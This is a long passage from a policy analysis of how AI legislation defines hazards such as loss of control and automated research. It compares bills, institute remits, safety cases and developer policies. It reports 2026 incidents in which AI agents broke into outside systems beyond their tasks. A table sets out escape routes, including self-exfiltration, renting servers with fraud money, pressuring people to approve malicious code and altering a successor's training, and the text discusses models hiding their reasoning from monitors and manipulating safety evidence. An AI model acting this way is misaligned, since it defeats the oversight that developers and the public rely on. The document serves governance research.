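The result would be different for a model whose developer had published the weights, because an agent that copies public files has not exfiltrated anything. Khan (2026) adds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that developers cannot observe incidents involving open-weight models after releasing the weights. Reporting duties therefore tend to miss the models most likely to replicate.

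No American statute or bill in the table makes a doubling of research pace a reason to act. In California, a developer's own framework might, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for such a doubling, but Anthropic could reply that the law concerns only catastrophic risks and that faster research is not one. A competitor whose framework did not mention research pace would have no such duty to dispute.

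To justify an emergency order, the regulator would have to link faster research to a more capable model, and that model to more than 50 casualties in one incident. A court would probably want to see the dangerous model before accepting the last step. By then, the regulator could act against the model itself and would no longer need the argument about research pace.

The definitions fit the weapons adviser case best, but the reporting rules fit it poorly. A developer that discovered its model had given a customer a working protocol for a biological weapon would not have to file an incident report under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act until the harm occurred. The federal bill would require a report of a harmless escape but not of this near miss. Its emergency power, however, would be easier to justify using after the near miss, which would be much better evidence of an impending catastrophe.

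California's law covers "expert-level assistance", while the federal bill covers assistance "that is not publicly available". In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the virus was already in the scientific literature, and the model helped people assemble a protocol. That could well be expert-level assistance, but under the federal wording, a company could argue that the help consisted of public information, even if few people could have put it together themselves. Both texts also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form.

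### Writing the tests later

Khan criticised a proposal for federal law that OpenAI published on June 2, 2026, but much of the criticism also applies to the bills that followed. OpenAI wanted companies to evaluate their models for cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Khan agreed that a narrow mandate is easier to administer in principle, but mainly objected that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no accepted measurements. The hardest practical problems therefore lie at the centre of the mandate, and companies cannot be held to a duty to monitor something that nobody can yet define.

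Khan thought even cyber and weapons capabilities lacked agreed evaluation methods, which fits the trouble developers have had with their own thresholds. Incidents can also be hard to define. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, but four years later the government still had not settled which incidents they must report.

In an answer Khan reprints, OpenAI says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, should develop the methods with developers, academic researchers and national security agencies, and should treat recursive self-improvement as an urgent priority. The FRONTIER Act would similarly give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and the Under Secretary would review them every year. Organisations applying to become assessors would propose their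 own benchmarks, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

Legislators often leave such details to agencies, and American courts generally allow it. Delegation is also the only realistic approach when developers rewrite their own thresholds every few months. Some duties don't need a benchmark. An investigator doesn't need a theory of loss of control to establish that a model's weights left the developer's systems, so a duty to report exfiltration could work almost immediately.

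Khan replies that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. If the agency writes its tests with the companies and depends on their measurements, a neutral statute could enforce the industry's preferences. Khan accepts that the agency needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

The delay is more troubling for emergency orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding needed for a final order, but only if the department has published relevant methods. If it has published none for loss of control, the Secretary can halt a model on that ground without a technical assessment. The Secretary therefore faces fewer technical constraints when less is known about how to measure a hazard, which is the reverse of what an enumerated mandate is meant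 to achieve. Congress could avoid this by requiring a provisional method, open to challenge, before any final order.

Khan also worried that Congress would displace state laws before the federal replacement worked. The FRONTIER Act appears to do this, because its bar on state rules has no delayed start date and would apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal channel for incident reports could take up to 180 days to open, and developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bar targets. The bill itself bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which leaves room to argue about whether it covers duties already in force.

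The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill also drops the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but an employee who did so would have no new protection against losing their job. This gap matters more for loss of control and automated research than for most hazards, because the company's own staff may be the only people who know about an incident. Congress could restore the protections and let the state laws lapse only when the federal duties replacing them take effect.

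## Whether a weapons-focused mandate shuts out the risks researchers rank highest

Khan's complaint that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement suggests a more general argument against narrow mandates:

1. A short list favours hazards that are specific, measurable and traceable to a culprit.
2. Loss of control and automated AI research do badly on all three counts.
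3. AI safety researchers rank these two hazards highest.
4. A short list therefore leaves out what matters most.

The premises do not fully support the conclusion. A list of hazards can favour weapons and still include other hazards. A narrow mandate also need not focus on weapons, because "narrow" describes how many hazards are on the list, not which ones. But if legislators tend to keep only the hazards that are easiest to define, the mandate could still exclude the risks researchers rank highest.

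The claim about culprits is weaker than it looks. When Claude models broke into outside systems in 2026, Anthropic had transcripts and could work out which model had acted and against whom. Investigators of an epidemic rarely have such good records. Courts also regularly hold people responsible for harm caused by things that have no intentions, such as a burst reservoir or an escaped zoo tiger. Tracing an agent becomes difficult only when copies of it run on strangers' machines, or when the developer has published the weights and anyone could have started it.

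Loss of control is mostly a problem of measurement. Automated research shares that problem and also has no direct victim, although the company responsible is easy to identify because it does the work deliberately and often boasts about it.

### What the surveys found

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors put loss of control first because it could be as severe as human extinction, though they accept that opinions vary on how likely it is. Someone who thinks an engineered epidemic is more probable could accept this reasoning and still put weapons at the top of a regulator's list.

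The evidence about AI safety researchers as a group is thin. At a 2026 summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 59 people estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, and nine people said 70 percent or more. But the question did not specify a cause, and people who attend such a summit have usually already decided that the danger is serious. The attendees also broadly agreed that risks from AI that does obey people, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove, deserve far more attention, and these risks are distinct from loss of control.

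Surveys of AI researchers at large give seemingly contradictory results. Bengio and his co-authors cite a late 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 15 percent of those invited took part. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

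By contrast, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. Existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns in thousands of answers that researchers wrote in their own words.

The two surveys asked different questions. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction might still worry more about something that is already happening, such as false information, and would then count towards the high figure in the first survey but not towards the 3 percent in the second. The absence from the top ten is harder to explain this way, because most researchers wrote about something else when nobody prompted them.

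Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although many did not know specific AI safety concepts. The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. The disagreement may therefore be about what kind of thing AI is, which better polling would not resolve.

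*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most relevant survey for a legislator because it compares many risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 risks. They expected the five most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information.

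In MIT's catalogue of AI risks, whose categories the study follows, "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities useful for hacking and making weapons as well as self-proliferation and AI development. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one expert on this category who was worried about "catastrophic misuse". The catalogue has a separate entry closer to loss of control, for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, and that entry is not in the top five.

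The study's probabilities are hard to take literally. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

or 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the true implication is lower, but experts who rate risks one at a time may not notice what their answers add up to. The bar was also fairly low. A loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and that is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. MIT reports that when the experts assumed sensible, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment.

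Many safety researchers do rank loss of control first, mainly because of how bad it could be, but the wider field does not. The surveys provide even less evidence about automated research, which they mostly include in broader categories. The argument against excluding these hazards can still hold on a weaker premise, that a hazard does not have to rank first to belong on a regulator's list. If a third or more of the field's published researchers see a one in ten chance of something as bad as extinction, legislators have reason to ask whether their list covers the ways it might happen.

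### The case against listing them

The best-known dissenters are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before a company trusts it with important ones, and that engineers can keep control of it with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict a few powerful models, partly because restrictions concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences.

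The 2026 incidents support part of this, since ordinary containment would probably have prevented the four at Anthropic. But the companies gave their agents hacking tasks before the agents had proved reliable.

The claim that adoption is slow also fits AI developers poorly. A hospital may need years to approve a new system, but a developer can use a new model in its own research the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the wider economy but wrong about AI developers, whose adoption matters most for automated research.

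Their argument does not favour a weapons list either. They would place most defences against misuse downstream of the model, for example at the point where a criminal orders genetic material. A legislator who accepted the whole argument would have little reason to give a regulator thresholds for AI models.

A more limited objection is that researchers have not explained clearly enough how loss of control would lead to catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, acknowledged that researchers had laid out these paths only "in broad strokes", and noted that computer viruses have long spread widely and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published 18 months later, gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own section among the priorities for research. Specialists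 still have work to do before a regulator can use their methods, but that is a reason to fund the research and does not make the hazard less serious.

### A Senate list with four threats

In April 2024, two Republican senators, a Democrat and an independent proposed federal oversight of the most advanced AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, describes the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from future models. The four threats it listed were biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear.

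The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* covers hardware, development and deployment, so officials could have examined a model before it went on sale. But the framework's purpose was limited to the four threats. If officials had learned that a model under development was secretly altering the training of its successor, the sabotage would have fallen outside that purpose unless they could connect it to one of those threats.

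The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, raised this objection within weeks. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI urged the senators to cover both misuse and the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems. It warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them, which a rule aimed at malicious users would not prevent.

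MIRI's objection applies the exclusion argument to a real proposal, but its remedy was modest. It praised the framework as one of the first legislative efforts to address extreme risks directly, and asked the senators to broaden the list rather than abandon it. If one of the most pessimistic groups in the field thought another entry would help, the omission looks like a choice the senators could have made differently.

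Congress never enacted the framework, and the bills introduced since then generally name loss of control. They define it badly in places, but their sponsors evidently thought a mandate about extreme risks could cover more than weapons. The four senators may have had good political reasons for limiting theirs to weapons. Republicans and Democrats can agree more easily that terrorists should not get nerve gas than that a computer program might resist its owner, and in 2024 there had been no break-ins by AI agents to cite.

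### How two institutes went beyond their remits

The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests advanced AI, and both shifted their public emphasis towards security in 2025. Their actions since then help test whether a focus on weapons excludes other hazards.

The American body was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to obey the same order. The new name does not mean the centre deals only with AI that surpasses people.

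The centre's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page published by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. The remit mentions covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems only in connection with adversaries' systems. The centre is also to assess the capabilities of American and foreign systems and the state of international competition. It could study automated research as part of that work, though as a sign of who is ahead rather than as a danger.

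In October 2026, however, the centre joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) in publishing guidance on AI agents that escape their limits. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. One is to look for channels through which an agent could copy model weights. Another is to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the company's security.

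The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt and the agent is still inside the company. The guidance also has a category for near misses.

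This definition is better than those in several of the bills. Unlike California's, it does not require an injury. It is narrower than H.R. 9917's unintended goals, because an agent that merely solves the wrong problem usually has not compromised a limit or a safeguard. The 2026 break-ins would probably count, since the models went beyond a task that their operators had meant to confine to a simulation. A company could still dispute whether an action was "significant", and the guidance leaves severity scores for future work.

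It also distinguishes these control incidents, which originate in an AI system, from ordinary cyber incidents, which target a computer system. An agent might make an unauthorised payment or operate machinery without hacking anything. The three agencies therefore recognised that a cyber entry would not cover the whole hazard, and they described what it would leave out.

NIST had been working towards this for some months. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which examined harms from malfunction and unintended actions alongside misuse and attacks on AI systems. But the centre's measurement work still leans towards human misuse. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift.

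Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the institute would drop ethical questions such as bias and devote itself to AI cyber threats. The technology secretary instead told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. But he also cited the warning that risks may come "from the models themselves", and said that the country must not ignore them.

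The institute's work since then fits the minister's account much better than the magazine's. It built RepliBench, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests after Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real developer. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) says the institute resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test design.

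On November 29, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about automated research. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) prints the parliamentary exchange in which Burnham read from the letter. The letter said that companies now use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence this is speeding up development, and that nobody knows whether AI could come to build better AI without people. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

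Neither the American nor the British institute let a list of weapons keep it from studying loss of control, and the British one has gone on to study automated AI research. The main reason may be that neither is a regulator. The American remit introduces its examples with "such as", and a research body that studies other risks doesn't restrict anyone. A company whose model a regulator had blocked would hire lawyers to argue that the regulator's authority covered only the listed weapons. The institutes' work shows that people who study AI weapons soon encounter control problems, but a weapons statute might not let officials act on them.

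Money and independence may matter more than the wording of the mandate, at least in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre has no permanent director, and in August Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Naming loss of control in the mandate would achieve little if the centre could not afford to test for it.

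Britain also shows how a broad commitment differs from a mandate. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Most voters would probably agree, but a regulator told to enforce it would have to decide whether a person who approves a thousand of an agent's decisions an hour is in control of them. Tucker would object to officials settling that question alone.

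### How much a weapons list would catch anyway

Defenders of a weapons list can reply that an AI system outside human control would still need some way to do serious harm. If rules on hacking and biology limit a system's abilities in those areas, they limit what it can do whether or not a person is directing it. Rules that protect model weights from theft should also make it harder for a model to copy its own weights elsewhere.

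The reply works much better for some routes than for others:

| What an uncontrolled AI system might do | Would a list of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats cover it? |
|---|---|
| Break into servers and run copies there | Mostly, through the cyber entry |
| Make or release a pathogen | Yes, through the biological entry |
| Take its own weights from the developer | Partly, if the rules on securing weights also cover agents with inside access |
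| Press a person to approve malicious code | Partly, since the code is a cyber matter but the pressure is not |
| Rent servers with money from fraud or honest work | Probably not |
| Alter the training of its successor | Probably not, if it already has permission to work on the training system |

The list leaves out the two routes that use ordinary permissions. A cyber rule covers a model's ability to get through defences, but an agent with a company credit card or the right to edit training code doesn't need to get through any.

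Closing most of the routes could still help a great deal, or hardly at all. Suppose a system has six routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and tries them all independently without anyone stopping it. It succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47

or 47 percent. If a weapons list closes four routes completely, the figure drops to 1 − 0.9^2 = 0.19, or 19 percent. But a system that gets only one attempt would have a 10 percent chance before the four closures and a 10 percent chance afterwards, because it can choose a route that is still open. These figures are invented, but a system that plans would go looking for the gap, so counting the closed routes overstates the protection.

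A mandate that covers cyber risks can protect against the model itself as well as malicious users, as OpenAI's safeguards for Astra did, but only if legislators require both kinds of protection.

A weapons list is easier to defend for automated research, because automated research does harm mainly through other dangers. If the list covers those dangers and officials test each new model while the company is still using it internally, they do not need to know how the model was made. But they would need to test more often as research sped up. If the pace of progress doubled, a regulator that tests every six months would have to test every three to see the same amount of change between tests.

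That defence fails if the list omits one of the dangers that automated research would bring about sooner. A regulator whose list has four weapons entries might catch a model that such research had made better at virology but overlook one that had become better at deceiving its overseers. The defence also relies on weapons tests keeping up with the models, which developers have found difficult.

Some short lists of risks already name loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the EU's code does, and Anthropic's proposal does too. These lists show that a narrow mandate can name loss of control, but not that a regulator could prove a case under that entry.

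### What wide discretion allowed in June 2026

If a narrow list might miss some risks, legislators could instead give officials broad power to stop dangerous AI. The American government's actions in June 2026 are an example of what can result.

An executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), but the Commerce Department imposed a licence on one company ten days later.

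It did so with an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a specific export needs a licence, without requiring a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed permission before giving any foreign person, including its foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

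Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Although the order concerned foreigners, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone worldwide because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, as EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) recounts. The government cited national security, but The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic received no specific details of the concern.

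The department ended the restriction on June 30. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that this came after the company added safeguards. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the restriction lasted 18 days.

It is hard to tell whether this was an abuse, which is part of the problem. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, so people could suspect the government of retaliating. But the safeguards suggest a real security concern, and Anthropic was not the only target. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Majone thought that an unelected body earns legitimacy largely by giving reasons. Without public reasons,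 neither courts nor voters could tell whether an order was justified or vindictive.

A mandate limited to weapons could still have allowed the order concerning the two models, because the concern seems to have been their security capabilities, and nearly every weapons list includes cyber threats. Officials did not state a hazard, publish a finding or give the company a chance to reply. They can be required to do all three whether or not their mandate covers loss of control.

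A short list gives some protection because an official has to say which entry applies, but how much depends on how precise the entries are. "Help with biological weapons" is much narrower than "national security", which can mean almost anything. An official could use a definition as loose as H.R. 9917's to stop practically any model. Under the October guidance's definition, the official would have to identify an uninstructed action and the limit it broke, neither of which is especially hard to check in a transcript.

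Demand for such powers is unlikely to go away. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that its median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order, which came shortly after the survey closed, might not strictly count because Fable 5 was already on sale, but it shows how quickly a government without a purpose-built law can find another power to use. Anthropic said at the time that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

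The facts would have to come from a body that can report them freely. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Some critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hoped the move would bring the centre influence and money. Both could be right, but a narrow mandate protects companies and the public less if those measuring the hazard work for people who want a particular answer.

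### Where the exclusion comes from

Leaving loss of control out of a mandate is a drafting choice. The senators left it out in 2024, and later bills included it. Federal agencies that started from cyber and biological threats have since written a usable definition of a control incident without needing a theory of machine motives.

The part of loss of control that officials can define well is an event, so a regulator would often act only after an agent had broken its limits, whereas a weapons threshold lets it act when a model first becomes capable of helping with a weapon. Replication tests can give some earlier warning, but models can still recognise propensity tests too easily. Loss of control would be a weaker entry in a mandate than biological weapons for some time, which is a reason to attach milder powers to it at first rather than leave it out.

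Automated research would be hard to regulate even if a mandate listed it. The pace of research is hard to measure and the harm is indirect, so officials would have trouble under any mandate that requires them to show a danger before they stop a company. A regulator with authority over every conceivable AI risk would still have to explain why a doubling of research speed justified an order, and it would have no better evidence than Anthropic has.

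The difficulty attributed to narrow mandates in the exclusion argument therefore affects broad ones too. A broad mandate would let officials act on their suspicions, as the Commerce Department could in June, but it would not give them better evidence. If researchers found a reliable measure of how much AI speeds up research, a narrow mandate could include it as easily as a broad one.

Until then, leaving loss of control out of a mandate is a worse mistake than leaving out automated AI research. Officials can catch many of the weapons risks of faster research by testing each new model for weapons capabilities. But if they have no authority over loss of control, nobody in government has the job of checking whether those models have become harder to supervise.

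## Other ways to write the mandate

A regulator that enforces a capability threshold has to show that a model has crossed it. Legislators can remove much of that burden by imposing other duties. They could require developers to argue that their systems are safe, report how much of their research is done by AI, report model escapes that cause no harm, or withhold certain permissions from their models. They could also keep a list of hazards but give it an expiry date.

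Two older laws regulate without a closed list. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 puts a general duty on every employer, and a 2010 American law lets a council of officials designate financial firms whose failure could endanger the economy. The same four questions apply to all seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does it reach the hazard? | Can a court review it? | How could a developer game it? | Who chooses the values? |
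|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Both hazards, if good evidence exists | Mostly the procedure | Selective evidence, lenient reviewers | Legislators, if they define acceptable risk |
| Reports on research automation | Automated research, as a warning | Easily | Convenient definitions | Legislators, because a report stops nothing |
| Triggers that need no harm | Loss of control, once it has begun | Yes, if the model's limits are on record | Vague limits, or not looking | Mostly legislators |
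| Limits on permissions | Loss of control, and some automated research | Easily | Approval without real checking | Legislators, if they name the uses |
| List that expires | Whatever is on it | Yes | Lobbying to let it lapse | Legislators, repeatedly |
| British general duty | Loss of control, if it endangers people | Yes | Paperwork | Largely judges and inspectors |
| Designation of firms | The company, whatever the hazard | Yes | Changing the business to escape | Largely officials |

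### Britain's general duty

British safety law before 1974 consisted largely of detailed rules for particular trades and machines. It did not cover millions of workers or any hazard that the rules didn't name. Under the 1974 Act, an employer must protect its staff and outsiders from risks to their health and safety, so far as is "reasonably practicable".

In court, a prosecutor must first show that the employer exposed people to a risk. The employer must then prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Judges still use a test from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

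A safety duty can be breached before anyone is hurt. In 1993, the Science Museum in London was prosecuted because its cooling system contained the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger was enough, and rejected the museum's argument that the prosecution had to prove people could actually have inhaled the bacteria. A similar duty on AI developers could cover a model that had escaped but had not yet harmed anyone. However, judges held in *R v Porter* (2008) that a risk must be real and not fanciful, and an AI developer would surely argue that a catastrophe nobody has ever seen is fanciful.

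Inspectors can also stop dangerous work immediately. In 2013 they banned the use of corroded stairways on a Chevron oil installation, but later tests showed that the metal was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that a tribunal hearing the company's appeal could consider those tests. An AI regulator with this power could act on incomplete evidence, and a company could get the order cancelled if better evidence later showed that its model was safe.

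Employers have long complained that the law is vague and encourages pointless paperwork. Ragnar Löfstedt, who reviewed it for the government in 2011, found no case for radical change and thought the main problem was how people applied the rules. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte complain instead that inspectors visit and prosecute too rarely.

The general duty works partly because industries have decades of accidents and common practice to show what a reasonable employer does. AI developers have little of either, so the first judges to apply the duty would have to decide how much progress to give up for safety. Parliament chose to favour safety over cost, but Tucker would probably think it left too much of the remaining choice to others. The duty also doesn't apply to the pace of research unless somebody can connect that pace to a risk to people.

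### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain began to require them offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. An operator now needs the regulator to accept its case before it can run an installation. For AI, the process could work like this:

1. Legislators state what the developer must show, for example that a model used inside the company will not secretly alter the training of its successor.
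2. The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.
3. Outside reviewers look for gaps.
4. The regulator accepts the case, rejects it or adds conditions, and the developer cannot use the model in that way without acceptance.
5. The developer revises the case whenever the model or its access changes.

OpenAI's work with Apollo Research has already produced a set of such claims. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo will assess whether training avoided rewarding subversion, whether strong tests fail to provoke it, whether internal use has been free of it, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

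How much confidence four such claims provide depends on how they fit together. Suppose reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, and the claims are independent. If the argument needs all four, it holds with probability

0.95^4 ≈ 0.81

or 81 percent. If any one of them would be enough to prevent a disaster, the argument fails with probability 0.05^4, or about six in a million. The claims are not really independent, because a model that recognised tests and hid its reasoning could undermine several at once. A regulator therefore has to examine the structure of the argument as well as each piece of evidence.

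A safety case can cover capability, propensity and access together, which a capability threshold cannot. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the evidence in a safety case may come from AI. Anthropic warns that once AI has automated research, it may also be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, so developers should consider whether their models have manipulated the evidence.

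Companies can also write safety cases to reach the answer they want. A British air force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. AI developers could easily make the same mistake about a model they use every day.

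### Anthropic's move from levels to arguments

Anthropic's policy originally tied capabilities to AI Safety Levels such as ASL-3 and required the company to have the matching safeguards in place when a model crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

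In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the future levels with recommendations that developers make a "strong argument" about each risk. It explained that listing specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It also dropped the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the wider change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had become hostile to regulation, and the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. To illustrate the ambiguity, it described a long laboratory trial of biological risk that gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such trials ended. On safeguards, it cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

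Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a reason that legislators considering thresholds should take seriously. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work while its competitors continued. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this created enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

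Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months rather than a true safety case. Karnofsky says a safety case is meant to show that a company has met a standard, whereas a Risk Report only has to describe the risk, whatever it is. He expects people to be more honest when an unwelcome conclusion does not trigger drastic consequences. Writing things down still seems to have some effect. After Anthropic published a report on its weapons safeguards in 2025, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

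The critics disagreed about how much had been lost. Williams and Freund, writing on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) research blog, at first disliked the change, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued reports that covered internal models and explained the company's decisions. But they objected that Anthropic still set its own goals, graded its own progress and chose what to redact. They also worried that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing more.

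Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because risk assessment was not keeping up with capabilities (reprinted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026). According to the forum discussion *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

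Anthropic answered part of the GovAI criticism in April. A trust that helps oversee the company can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. But the July version allows Anthropic to split a report among several reviewers, as long as every section goes to at least one of them. Splitting the report makes sense when virologists review one chapter and security experts another, but it could leave nobody outside the company able to judge the whole argument.

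A law requiring safety cases would restore the pressure that Karnofsky described, which is a reason to have somebody other than the developer choose the reviewers and judge the result. Competitors would at least face the same requirement, which would remove the strongest argument for dropping the pause. Courts could check that the regulator had followed its procedure and given reasons, but they would be reluctant to decide whether a model was safe. Legislators would still have to say how much risk is acceptable and whether a model's benefits count in its favour. If the law required only a "strong argument", whoever read the argument would make those choices.

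### Reviewers inside the companies

Outsiders cannot judge a safety case well from the developer's summary. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument fits the 2026 incidents well.

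Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators into their offices that autumn, on different terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
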